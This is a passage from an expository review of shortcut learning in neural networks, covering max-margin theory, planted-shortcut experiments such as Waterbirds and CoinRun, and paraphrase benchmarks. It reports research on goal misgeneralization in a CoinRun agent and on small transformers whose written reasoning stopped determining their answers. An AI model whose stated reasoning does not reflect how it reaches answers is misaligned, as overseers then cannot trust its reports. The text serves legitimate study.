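Some of their larger experiments support this account better than others. In Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with artificial colours, the colour agreed with the label in 85 percent of training examples on average, and the digit's shape in only 75 percent. After ordinary training, accuracy was 23.7 percent on images whose colour mostly disagreed with the label. Starvation isn't needed to explain this failure, because even an ideal learner would follow the colour, as in the log-odds case. The celebrity photographs are better evidence because the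 hair itself determines the label. A network with an average accuracy of 94.6 percent got only 40.4 percent on blond men, who made up 0.85 percent of the training data.

### Geometric skew

Nagarajan and colleagues looked for the simplest setting in which a model would still take a shortcut. They considered only linear classifiers and imposed five conditions, each of which rules out a known reason for failure:

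- The core feature determines the label.
- Its distribution is the same in training and in use.
- Given the label, the core and spurious features are independent.
- In training, the spurious feature takes only two values, such as grass and sand.
- The input lists the core and spurious features separately, so the model does not have to disentangle them.

In the simplest version of this setting, the core feature is exactly +1 or −1. With unlimited training time, gradient descent on such data approaches the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest weights that give every example a score of at least 1 for the right label. Let w be the weight on the core feature and v the weight on the background. Cows on grass require w + v ≥ 1, and cows on sand require w − v ≥ 1. The smallest weights that satisfy both are w = 1 and v = 0, so the classifier ignores the background, however rare cows on sand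 are.

The shortcut returns when some cows are harder to recognise than others, as is true of real cows. Suppose shape is a score from 0 to 1. Among thousands of cows on grass, the hardest to recognise has a shape score of 0.2, while the few cows on sand all score 1. The requirements become 0.2w + v ≥ 1 for the hardest cow on grass and w − v ≥ 1 for the cows on sand. Using shape alone would require w = 5. The smallest solution is w = 1.67 and v = 0.67, which uses the background to help classify the difficult cows on grass. This classifier fits the training data perfectly, but it mislabels any cow on sand with a shape score below 0.4.

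Nagarajan and colleagues call this imbalance a geometric skew. In images of digits and everyday objects, they observed that the weights needed to separate the classes by core features grow with the number of examples. They suspect this is because larger samples contain more unusual cases, but they do not prove it. The majority group, where background and label agree, is much larger than the minority group, so separating its classes by core features takes larger weights.

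Their theorem takes the ratio r between the size of the weights needed for the minority alone and the size needed for all the data, using only core features. If the background is +1 or −1, its weight v in the max-margin classifier satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ v ≤ 1/r − 1

If r is close to 1, the upper bound keeps v close to zero. If r is below 1/16, the lower bound puts v above one half, and reversing the background then changes the score by more than 1, which is enough to misclassify any example that only just met the required score. The proof applies to linear classifiers under the five conditions. For deep networks, Nagarajan and colleagues offer the geometry as an intuition, with supporting experiments.

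### Statistical skew

Gradient descent may take an extremely long time to reach the max-margin classifier, even when that classifier ignores the background. In the earlier case where the core feature is exactly +1 or −1, all examples have the same influence at the start. The first step therefore raises the weight on the background 2p − 1 times as much as the weight on the core feature, where p is the share of examples in which the background agrees with the label. At p = 0.95, the background weight rises 90 percent as much as the core weight.

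Later steps correct this very slowly. Nagarajan and colleagues analysed the exponential loss, e^(−z), which behaves much like cross-entropy once the model is confident. In this example the weight on the background settles near ½ ln(p/(1 − p)), or 1.47 for p = 0.95, which is half the weight of the spurious feature in the log-odds example. The weight on the core feature keeps growing, but only like ln t, where t is the training time. The ratio of the background weight to the core weight therefore shrinks like 1/ln t, so halving it requires squaring the training time, for instance from a thousand steps to a million. They proved upper and lower bounds of this form for linear classifiers in any task that meets the five conditions and has no geometric skew.

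In this example, the core feature always has a larger weight than the background, so even a reversed background would not cause mistakes. Mistakes appear if the background is more vivid in use than in training, or if the core feature is faint in some examples.

To test the effect in neural networks without any geometric skew, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of each training image, one whose spurious feature agreed with the label and one whose spurious feature disagreed. They then repeated the agreeing copies until they outnumbered the disagreeing ones ten to one. Repeating an image adds no new points to separate, so only the statistics changed. Networks trained on the unbalanced set were more vulnerable to changes in the spurious feature than networks trained on the balanced set, for both digits and everyday objects.

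*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a related condition for very wide networks, again in the neural tangent kernel regime. These networks learn the spurious feature first if its strength, multiplied by 2α − 1, exceeds that of the core feature, where α measures how regularly the spurious feature goes with the label. At α = 0.95, the spurious feature has to be only about 11 percent stronger than the core feature to be learned first.

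### Networks that have to combine inputs

In the linear examples, the core feature is as simple as the spurious one, but the intended pattern is often more complicated. Experiments with planted shortcuts suggest that networks tend to learn simple patterns first. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved a result of this kind for two-layer networks without treating them as approximately linear. In their task, the label depends on whether two inputs, each +1 or −1, differ. Neither input alone gives any information about the label, so the network has to combine them. A third input matches the label in all but a small share λ of examples, and the remaining inputs are noise.

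At first, the weights for the third input and for the correct combination both grow exponentially, but those for the third input have a large head start. Once the third input makes the network confident about most examples, the gradients from those examples shrink and the weights for the combination almost stop growing, much as in gradient starvation. LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that the network's accuracy approaches 100 percent on examples where the third input agrees with the label and 0 percent where it disagrees. This happens even when there is enough data that the network would learn the combination if the third input were uninformative.

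The proof requires λ to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. If λ stays fixed, the weight on the third input stops growing when its contribution to the score reaches ln((1 − λ)/λ), which is 2.94 for λ = 0.05. The remaining errors on the minority then push the network towards the right combination. In a simplified model of a single neuron, the combination grows at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ). This rate is 0.28 when 5 percent of examples disagree and 0.014 when 0.1 percent do, which is twenty times slower. In simulations with a large enough λ, the network eventually classified both groups correctly, but some of its neurons still responded to the third input.

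The choice of training method may also matter. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* proves that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each step from a random batch of examples, favours a shortcut in the XOR model. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) models training as a competition between parts of a network, and concludes that SGD favours core features while gradient descent on the whole data set favours shortcuts. The two results may be compatible, because LaBonte and Muthukumar's XOR proof needs very large batches, which remove most of the randomness. Neither result shows what happens with the batch sizes and deep networks that developers use.

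Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, explain why learning often proceeds in stages. They measure a solution's complexity by the number of units it needs, where a unit may be a neuron, an image filter or an attention head (the part of a transformer that relates one part of a text to another). They prove that the best solution for a small network is also a point in a larger one where the gradient is zero. Training can stay near such a point for a while, with the loss hardly falling, before it brings another unit into use. The network would then learn a shortcut that needs one unit before a core pattern that needs several.

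These zero-gradient points exist in deep networks too, but Zhang and colleagues analysed the path of training only for two-layer models, including simplified attention. The stages also depend on small or specially structured initial weights, and generally disappear when the initial weights are large and random. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) derives a similar order for a simplified attention model, which learns one feature per head, starting with the strongest.

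### Surface patterns in transformers

Language models appear to learn surface statistics early. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026), a position paper on the study of training, cites evidence that their predictions first follow how common each word is, and that they soon develop a part that predicts each word from the one before it. It also offers another explanation, that simple patterns may be learned first just because they occur more often in the data. If so, a complicated pattern that was common enough would also be learned early.

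A transformer can also settle on a simpler rule without an i.i.d. test revealing it. In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) computed labels from bit strings, then flipped some of the bits at random and trained transformers on the noisy strings. For many randomly chosen rules, the transformers reached nearly the best possible accuracy on new noisy strings but had not learned the rule that produced the labels. Peters and colleagues attribute this partly to a bias towards rules whose output seldom changes when one bit changes.

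Noise in the data can also lead training to the wrong rule. Suppose the rule is to answer "yes" only if three bits are all 1, and each bit has a 25 percent chance of being flipped. When a damaged string shows three 1s, the probability that the original also had three 1s is only 0.75³, or about 42 percent. The best rule for the damaged strings is therefore to answer "no" every time. As in the log-odds example, even a learner with no bias would choose the wrong rule.

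*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves a bias of this kind for transformers with random parameters, before any training. The theory implies that transformers should be effectively unable to learn FIRST, a function that returns the first bit of a string. But trained transformers do learn it for strings of ordinary length, so a proof about random parameters is an unreliable guide to what transformers can learn.

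### Why more data of the same kind may not help

More i.i.d. data does not change the relation between the two patterns. In the log-odds example, a million extra examples would only make the estimates of the weights 2.20 and 2.94 more precise. If the spurious pattern always occurs with the right answer, as location did for the stars and moons, more such examples cannot separate it from the intended pattern. Many different models then fit the data equally well, which is called underspecification.

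Training examples in which the core and spurious features disagree do help, and sometimes a few are enough. If slightly more than one in nine training examples came from a setting where the spurious feature was random, that feature would agree with the label less than 90 percent of the time overall. The model would then follow the core feature whenever the two disagreed, and it would be 90 percent accurate in every setting in the table. If the spurious feature were reversed in those examples instead of random, slightly more than one in eighteen would be enough.

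Repeating the rare images of cows on sand until the groups are equal in size removes a statistical skew. It does not remove a geometric skew, because copies leave the max-margin classifier unchanged. Removing a geometric skew requires new images of cows on sand, including some in which the cow is hard to recognise.

Ordinary data often contains a few examples in which the patterns disagree, and collecting more data adds more of these examples. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) propose a way to calculate when there are enough of them for training to settle on the right pattern. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. This description consists of a rule, whose length is fixed, and corrections where the rule leaves the label uncertain, whose total length grows with the number of examples.

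Suppose a shortcut is right 95 percent of the time and the core pattern is always right. Correcting the shortcut's errors takes about 0.29 bits per example. If the core rule takes 10,000 bits more to describe, its total description becomes shorter than the shortcut's only after about 35,000 examples. If the shortcut is right 99 percent of the time, this takes about 124,000 examples. If the core pattern is right only 90 percent of the time, correcting its errors takes more bits than correcting the shortcut's, so no amount of data makes it the better choice.

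Extra data can even make a model less robust. Marty and colleagues added small watermarks to coloured digits, with different patterns for different sources of data. The watermarks predicted the labels better than the digits' shapes did, but networks had to learn many arbitrary patterns to use them. As the training set grew, networks first relied more on shape, then abandoned it for the watermarks. Across the experiments, the training-set sizes at which networks switched features correlated at 0.976 with the sizes the theory predicted. The theory assumes that each candidate rule uses separate features, but real networks mix them, and the tests used only these artificial images.

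More examples may also slow training. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) reports that transformers with a fixed training budget sometimes end up less accurate when they train on a larger number of distinct i.i.d. examples. In its artificial tasks, each feature was whether a chosen set of bits contained an odd number of 1s.

Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, trained eight-layer transformers to decide whether a statement follows from a list of facts and rules. In randomly generated problems, simple counts partly predict the answer. For example, the number of times the statement appears had a correlation of 0.43 with whether it was provable. To separate such counts from provability, Vompa and Tammet added pairs of nearly identical problems with opposite answers, which reduced the correlation to 0.08. They argue that a model would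 need very large weights to tell such pairs apart by counts, and standard regularisation discourages large weights.

They then tested the models on problems from a different generator. On problems no larger or deeper than those in training, the added pairs raised the accuracy of direct answers by 7.1 percentage points if the models had also trained on step-by-step solutions. Without those solutions, there was no measurable gain (−0.6 points, with an uncertainty of 7.8). When the test included larger problems that also needed longer chains of reasoning, the pairs added 7.8 points whether or not the models had trained on step-by-step solutions.

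## Experiments with planted shortcuts

Researchers plant shortcuts to find out how networks larger than those in the proofs behave. They build training data in which a chosen pattern correlates with the right answer and train a model on it. They then test the model on data where the pattern still holds and on data where it is missing, random or reversed. If nothing else differs between the two tests, any fall in accuracy comes from the model's reliance on the planted pattern. Ordinary data rarely allows such a clean comparison, because nobody knows all the patterns in it and removing one usually disturbs others.

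In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) made each image by placing a handwritten digit and a small photograph of a vehicle one above the other. In the first class the digit was always 0 and the vehicle a car, and in the second the digit was always 1 and the vehicle a truck. After training networks on 50,000 of these images, they replaced one half of each test image with the same half of a randomly chosen image, so that this half no longer carried information about the label.

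Randomising the digits reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while randomising the vehicles changed neither their accuracy nor their confidence. They were as confident about a 0 joined to a truck as about a 0 joined to a car. Shah and colleagues found this with all four network designs they tried. The vehicles were learnable, since one of the designs reached 95.4 percent accuracy when trained on them alone. With the digits randomised, the networks' consistency about the vehicle is 0.5, the same as for the cow and camel classifier on random backgrounds.

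### Easy patterns that displace better ones

A network that uses only the digits loses no accuracy on an i.i.d. test, because the digits always match the label. Shah and colleagues also built a data set in which the easy pattern was less reliable than the hard ones. Each example was a list of 50 numbers, scrambled by a random rotation. Before the rotation, the sign of one number gave the label, except in a tenth of the examples, where that number was uninformative. A model that used this number alone could therefore be at most 95 percent accurate. Each of the other 49 numbers determined the label perfectly, but the pattern was more complicated, with the two labels alternating across seven bands of values.

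Networks trained on the 49 banded numbers alone reached 100 percent accuracy on new examples. With the easy number added, they reached only about 95 percent and did not use the bands at all. An extensive search over training settings did not help. These networks got 98 to 99.9 percent of their training examples right, so they must have memorised most of the exceptions instead of learning the bands. The easy number was the worst single predictor of the training labels among the 50, whereas the shortcut in the log-odds example was the best. Adding the easy number lowered accuracy even on an i.i.d. test.

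Shah and colleagues defined simplicity exactly, as the number of straight pieces that a decision boundary needs, but nobody can count those pieces for photographs. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) used a broader notion, availability, or how easily a network can extract a feature from its input. The experiments varied availability independently of predictivity, or how often the feature indicates the right label. The data had two features, both spread across the same 100 inputs. The core feature indicated the right label 90 percent of the time, and the shortcut feature at most 90 percent. Multiplying the shortcut feature by a constant made it more available without adding any information.

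Some reliance on a less predictive feature is sensible, because it still carries information. Hermann and colleagues therefore defined shortcut bias as the network's reliance on the shortcut minus that of the statistically best classifier. When both features were right 90 percent of the time, networks favoured the amplified one. With enough amplification, they favoured it even when it was less predictive. For example, networks were biased towards a shortcut that was right 85 percent of the time when it was 64 times as strong as the core feature, and this bias grew with the number of layers.

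Linear models had little bias in Hermann and colleagues' experiments because both features make errors. A linear model then has a single best solution, and rescaling a feature does not change that solution's predictions. In the gradient starvation example, both features always matched the label, so many weightings of the linear model fitted the data, and training stopped at one that favoured the larger feature.

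Hermann and colleagues derived a rule for which of two features a wide two-layer network is more sensitive to. It is the feature with the larger product aμ, where a is the feature's amplification and μ is the distance of each class's average from the boundary between the classes, measured in standard deviations. A feature that is right 90 percent of the time has μ = 1.28, and one that is right 85 percent of the time has μ = 1.04, so amplifying the second feature 24 percent more than the first would be enough to make the network more sensitive to it. The derivation uses several approximations, and it predicts only which sensitivity is larger, not by how much. The difference first appears in the ninth derivative of their sensitivity measure, so it could be very small.

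Hermann and colleagues found the same preference in images. They drew a circle and a square at random positions, with the colour of each indicating the label. ResNet-18, a standard image network, relied too much on the larger shape's colour, even when the smaller shape's colour was more predictive. This may help explain why image models so often use backgrounds, which tend to cover more of a picture than the object does.

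A model that learns an easy pattern does not always keep relying on it. In *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026) trained small transformers on arithmetic problems of the form a × b − c, each followed by a written intermediate step and then the answer. All numbers were remainders after division by 97. They corrupted the problem in 1 percent of the examples and the intermediate step in 10 percent. A model could compute the answer from the intermediate step, which takes one operation and is right about 90 percent of the time, or from the original problem, which takes two operations and is right about 99 percent of the time.

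The transformers first learned to use the step. Later in training they switched to using the problem and ignored the step, so their written reasoning no longer determined their answers. Shah and colleagues' networks never switched to the more reliable pattern. One possible reason is that those networks could memorise their exceptions, which left little error to correct. Memorising would have been much harder for the transformers, which had two million examples.

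### How many exceptions it takes

Natural correlations usually have exceptions, and the best-known planted data set, Waterbirds, includes some on purpose. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). In the training set, 95 percent of the waterbirds are in front of an ocean or lake, and 95 percent of the landbirds in front of a forest. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, has only 56 of the 4,795 training images.

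Sagawa and colleagues used standard training on Waterbirds for a ResNet-50 network pretrained on other images. The network classified every training image correctly and averaged 97.3 percent accuracy on test images, but its accuracy on the worst group was only 60.0 percent. The average weights each group by its share of the training set. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2 percent of that set, so misclassifying all of them would lower the average by at most 1.2 points.

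The gap also depends on how long the network trains. The 60.0 percent result came after 300 passes through the data. After a single pass, average accuracy was already 93.8 percent, but worst-group accuracy was 6.7 percent. This fits the theory that gradients favour easy features at first and exceptions correct them only slowly.

*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (Gowda, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports a standard network's results for all four groups. The researchers used this network as a baseline for a remedy.

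| Group | Training images | Accuracy under standard training (Gowda and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | about 3,500 | 95.3% |
| Waterbirds on water | about 1,060 | 77.0% |
| Landbirds on water | about 180 | 40.8% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 12.5% |

The two studies trained their networks differently, so the lower figure from 2026 does not mean that networks have become worse. The table also shows that worst-group accuracy is a flawed measure of reliance on the background. Gowda and colleagues' network missed almost a quarter of the waterbirds even when they were on water, so it was weak on waterbirds in general. Comparing the same kind of bird on both backgrounds removes this effect. Accuracy was 64 percentage points lower on the wrong background for waterbirds and 55 points lower for landbirds. If half the birds of each kind are on each background, the network's consistency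 is 0.51 for waterbirds and 0.57 for landbirds, close to the minimum of 0.5.

Exceptions were much more effective in a video game. In CoinRun, a player starts at the left of a level and has to avoid obstacles and reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent, a model that chooses actions, by rewarding it only for getting the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still avoided obstacles well but usually ran past the coin to the end. They call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent keeps its skills but uses them for the wrong goal.

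An agent that ignored the coin would still bump into it sometimes, so Langosco and colleagues worked out how often it would hit an invisible coin. Their agent missed the real coin somewhat less often than an invisible one, so it did not ignore the coin entirely. When they placed the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels, the agent missed it far less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level also reached coins elsewhere.

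Five percent of exceptions left a large gap in Waterbirds, while 2 percent did much to prevent the failure in CoinRun. The absolute numbers may matter more than the percentages. The 5 percent in Waterbirds was only 56 photographs, which a network can easily memorise. CoinRun's levels come from a program that can produce as many as needed. *CoinRun* (2023), which found the same failure in its own agent, used 100,000 training levels, and 2 percent of those would be 2,000 different exceptions. The kind of task matters too. In a maze where the agent had to find a piece of cheese, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the top right corner. The agent kept relying on the location until that region was quite large.

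### Which pattern the model has learned

A planted pattern often comes with others. In CoinRun's training levels, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall, so an agent that ran to the end might have learned to move right or to move to the wall. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and ran through it every time, so it had learned to move right.

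The critic, another component of the same system, had learned a different pattern. During training, it estimates how much reward the agent can still expect, and the agent's behaviour adjusts to these estimates. The critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. Neither component had learned the intended pattern, and the patterns they had learned favoured different behaviour at the wall.

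Sometimes the training data does not determine which pattern is intended. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89 percent of the time. Choosing the gem is a mistake only if the designers cared about the line's shape and not its colour, and the reward did not specify which mattered.

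Language models pose the same problem, because the wording, grammar and subject of a sentence tend to vary together. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar et al., 2025) tested whether models tie sentence structure to subject matter. The researchers built 21,606 training examples from facts in Wikipedia, covering 17 relations such as a place's country or a work's genre. Each relation had its own sentence structure, a fixed sequence of parts of speech. For example, a city "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" its country. The researchers kept all the sentences this vague so that the words would not reveal the relation.

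They fine-tuned OLMo-2, a family of open language models, on these examples and then tested whether the models completed sentences with the right country, genre and so on. Some test sentences used the relation's structure from training, and others used the structure of a different relation. They also replaced words with antonyms or paraphrased the sentence to change its structure. The table shows the share of correct completions.

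| Parameters | Training wording: own / borrowed structure | Antonyms: own / borrowed structure | Paraphrase: own / borrowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.93 / 0.42 | 0.90 / 0.41 | 0.53 / 0.44 |
| 7 billion | 0.92 / 0.51 | 0.90 / 0.49 | 0.75 / 0.63 |
| 13 billion | 0.94 / 0.40 | 0.93 / 0.56 | 0.84 / 0.50 |

On the training wording, the models scored 41 to 54 points lower when a relation's sentence used another relation's structure, and the largest model's score fell the most. Substituting antonyms made almost no difference to the scores as long as the structure stayed the same, even though it should have changed the meaning. Larger models did better on paraphrases of a relation's own sentence, but not consistently better on paraphrases of a sentence borrowed from another relation.

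Shaib and colleagues conclude that the models had tied structure to subject, but the learned pattern also seems to include some of the words, or at least whether the sentence reads naturally. When the researchers filled a relation's structure with random words of the right parts of speech, the share of correct completions fell to between 0.13 and 0.24. A model that relied only on the sequence of parts of speech would have done as well as before.

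Some of the lost points may also reflect ambiguity in the vague sentences rather than a failure to understand them. A model asked to complete a sentence about what Mozart is associated with could reasonably answer "Salzburg" or "composer", and the sentence structure may be the only clue to which answer is scored as correct. Using that clue is a sensible response to the training data.

### Finding the right comparison

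Planting a pattern isolates its effect only if nothing else changes between the two tests. This is easy when researchers paste birds onto backgrounds, but harder when they select natural recordings. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, wanted sounds that really occur together. To plant laughter as a shortcut for applause, they chose applause clips that also contained laughter, and clips without laughter for the other four classes. They did the same for four more pairs, with 500 clips per class, and trained a classifier on each of the five data sets. They also trained five comparison classifiers on clips without the planted sounds.

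The table gives each classifier's score with and without the planted sound in the target clips. The score is the average of the share of target clips that the classifier recognises and the share of other clips that it recognises as something else. The last column gives the drop in the comparison classifier's score, and a negative drop means the score rose.

| Target and planted sound | With planted sound | Without it | Drop | Drop for comparison classifier |
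|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 94.3 | 86.8 | 7.5 | −9.8 |
| Bird, wind | 88.9 | 71.3 | 17.6 | 8.3 |
| Car, male speech | 89.7 | 76.7 | 13.0 | 0.6 |
| Liquid, female speech | 84.7 | 57.9 | 26.8 | 0.0 |
| Dog, clock | 79.1 | 79.7 | −0.6 | −3.5 |

The first four drops are statistically significant, and Bolaños and colleagues count those four shortcuts as learned. But the target clips with and without the planted sound are different recordings, so one set may be easier to classify. The comparison classifiers can be used to check this because they had no opportunity to learn the shortcut. The bird clips with wind were easier even for the comparison classifier, so only about 9 points of the 17.6-point drop are evidence of a shortcut. Each score has a margin of error of 5 to 8 points, so an effect of this size is uncertain. Laughter, however, made the applause clips harder for the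 comparison classifier, so the real effect of that shortcut is probably closer to 17 points than to 7.5.

The clock predicted the dog label in the training data as perfectly as laughter predicted applause, but the dog classifier did not come to depend on it. A ticking clock may be less available than a bark, in Hermann and colleagues' sense, though Bolaños and colleagues did not test this. They mainly wanted to check a tool that describes in words which parts of a recording drive a classifier's predictions. Planted shortcuts suit this purpose because the researchers know what the tool should find. The tool identified laughter and both kinds of speech, but described the wind only as a "continuous sound".

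The right comparison matters even more in a second experiment by Wang and colleagues, on shortcuts in step-by-step arithmetic. The problems had the form (a − b) × c or (a + b) × c, and the written step was d × c, where d is the value of the bracket. All numbers were remainders after division by 38. The researchers treated c = 0, 2 or 19 as a shortcut because the answer is then often 0, and a model might guess it without working out d. The link is strong only when c is 0, which always gives 0, or 19, which gives 0 half the time. When c is 2, the answer is 0 only one time in nineteen.

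Wang and colleagues replaced d in the written step with a random number and measured how much the model's prediction changed. On the shortcut problems, the prediction changed less than on problems in general, and the models more often reached the right answer after writing a wrong step. Wang and colleagues conclude that shortcuts encourage models to skip steps.

However, a model that follows every step would produce the same differences, because anything multiplied by 0 is 0. After a random replacement of d, a perfect step-by-step calculator would still give its original answer in about 52 percent of the shortcut problems, compared with 8 percent of all problems. The comparison can therefore show that the models skipped steps only if the gap exceeds the one arithmetic alone produces. The earlier experiment with corrupted steps is better evidence, because following a corrupted step and skipping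 it lead to different answers.

Shaib and colleagues' check on released models has a related problem. They took three tasks from a public collection of instructions and tested each model with many prompt templates. For each question, they counted a template as familiar if the model answered correctly with it and unfamiliar otherwise. They then replaced words in the templates with synonyms. In classifying messages as positive or negative, OLMo-2 with 7 billion parameters had an accuracy of 0.85 with familiar templates and 0.48 with unfamiliar ones. GPT-4o scored 0.69 and 0.36, and Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.33 with both.

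The researchers sorted the templates by whether the model had succeeded with them, so any model that is sensitive to wording would tend to show such a gap. A slightly altered version of a successful prompt is likely to succeed again, whatever the reason for the first success. Shaib and colleagues also note that OLMo-2 was the only model they could confirm had trained on these tasks, and they did not test reasoning models. The synthetic experiment is therefore much stronger evidence of a link between structure and subject than the check on released models.

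### Planted patterns and natural ones

Planted patterns can be far stronger than anything in ordinary data. Gowda and colleagues gave each of ten classes of photographs its own colour tint. A network trained on the tinted photographs scored 16.5 percent in their shortcut test, little better than guessing, while the same kind of network scored 94.8 percent on the ordinary version of the photographs. Handwritten zeros and ones are also much easier to tell apart than most things people want a model to recognise. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note that earlier demonstrations of extreme simplicity bias used partly artificial data because features are easier to define in such data.

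Natural correlations can be just as damaging. Besides Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues tested two data sets in which they had planted nothing. On the celebrity photographs, average accuracy was 94.8 percent and worst-group accuracy was 41.1 percent, a larger gap than on Waterbirds. Pezeshki and colleagues found similar accuracies. In the second data set, the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" and "nothing" are correlated with contradiction in this data set because of how crowd workers wrote the sentences. Average accuracy was 82.5 percent and worst-group accuracy was 65.7 percent.

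Results from naturally occurring correlations are more realistic but harder to interpret. The hair of the few blond men in the celebrity photographs might be harder to classify for reasons unrelated to the correlation, such as its length or less reliable labels. In Waterbirds, the researchers chose the backgrounds, so they could put the same kinds of bird in front of either one.

Researchers can also vary the strength of the planted pattern, which tells us more than a test at one strength. Hermann and colleagues trained networks on versions of Waterbirds in which the bird predicted the label correctly 99 percent of the time and the reliability of the background varied. As the background became more reliable, accuracy on birds shown against the wrong background fell much faster than it would have for the statistically best classifier. Making the birds larger, removing patches of the background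 or removing its colour all raised that accuracy. The harm a correlation does therefore depends on how prominent the spurious pattern is in the image, as well as on how often it matches the label.

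## Tests that keep the question and change how it is put

Researchers who plant a shortcut know which pattern to vary in the test. Nobody has a full list of the patterns a released language model has learned, so testers usually ask a question in several forms that have the same right answer, or that the same method solves, and compare the results. A model that succeeds on one form and fails on another is inconsistent about the question, whatever the cause.

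Ribeiro and colleagues turned this idea into a general method in 2020 with CheckList, which builds invariance tests from sentence templates. Testers found three times as many bugs with it, according to Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues compiled 328 paraphrases covering 38 kinds of fact, and found that the language models of the time often gave different answers when the wording changed. Mirzadeh and colleagues extended the approach to arithmetic in 2024 with GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that changes details such as the names and numbers in school problems from a collection called GSM8K. These small changes, or an added clause irrelevant to the answer, could shift scores a great deal. The models tested dated from 2024 or earlier. In a newer test, Faghih and colleagues made a milder change, rewording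 GSM8K problems but keeping the numbers. GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, got a different result on only about 3 percent of the problems.

### Four benchmarks in many wordings

Faghih and colleagues took 1,129 questions about hard-to-recall facts from SimpleQA, 511 questions that invite popular misconceptions from TruthfulQA, 989 school arithmetic problems from GSM8K, and 152 harder mathematics problems from MATH-500. None of the questions were multiple-choice.

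The researchers prompted GPT-4.1-mini to paraphrase each question by changing either its structure, for example by reordering the clauses, or its tone, for example to formal, casual or polite. They discarded any paraphrase that shared 80 percent or more of its words with the original, then asked GPT-4.1-mini whether each remaining one could replace the original in any context. Finally, a smaller model, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, had to find that the original and the paraphrase each followed from the other. On GSM8K, about eight paraphrases per question remained.

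The 13 models included four from OpenAI, two 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama, and six sizes of Qwen 3. The newest were GPT-4.1 and Qwen 3, both from 2025, so the results do not cover the strongest models of late 2026.

Average accuracy usually changed by less than 5 percentage points when the wording changed, and never by more than 7.3. Results on individual questions changed much more. The result on the original wording differed from the majority result for up to 23.3 percent of questions, and up to 47.6 percent of the sets of wordings contained conflicting results. The table shows the results for six of the models on GSM8K.

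| Model | Accuracy, original wording | Average accuracy, all wordings | Original result differs from majority | Sets with conflicting results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, 0.6 billion parameters | 62.7% | 58.3% | 17.7% | 47.6% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 77.8% | 71.4% | 13.7% | 34.0% |
| Qwen 3, 4 billion | 90.8% | 85.6% | 5.7% | 23.1% |
| Qwen 3, 32 billion | 94.2% | 88.9% | 4.1% | 16.5% |
| GPT-4o | 94.0% | 89.2% | 2.9% | 16.4% |
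| GPT-4.1 | 94.0% | 89.7% | 3.1% | 15.1% |

Larger versions of Qwen 3 were generally more consistent than smaller ones. Letting them reason at length before answering made them more accurate and more consistent, but many of their results still changed with the wording.

A model's answers to different wordings of a question can conflict even when none of them is right. On SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, the researchers classed each response as right, wrong or not attempted. Qwen 3 with 1.7 billion parameters had conflicting results on 47.2 percent of SimpleQA questions, but its average accuracy was only 0.9 percent. If each question had nine wordings, the model could have answered at most about 8 percent of the questions correctly in any wording. In most of the conflicts, it must therefore have answered wrongly in some wordings and declined to answer in others.

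The same distinction matters for a remedy that Faghih and colleagues tried. Some models could answer up to 30 percent more questions in at least one wording than in the original, so the researchers told models to paraphrase each question before answering it. On part of SimpleQA, six of seven models then gave more right answers. But GPT-3.5's right answers rose only from 9.2 to 12.3 percent, while its wrong answers rose from 39.5 to 68.2 percent. It attempted many more questions, and the share of its attempts that were right fell from 19 to 15 percent. For GPT-4.1, that share rose from 44 to 45 percent.

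Rewording can also help test whether a model has memorised a benchmark, because a model that had memorised the original questions should do worse when the wording changes. On TruthfulQA, however, five of the 13 models were more accurate on average across all wordings than on the original, and models often failed the original question but got most of its paraphrases right. Faghih and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to wording can look like memorisation. The GSM8K results support this view less, because every model's average accuracy fell by 3.3 to 6.4 points.

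### When the paraphrase is at fault

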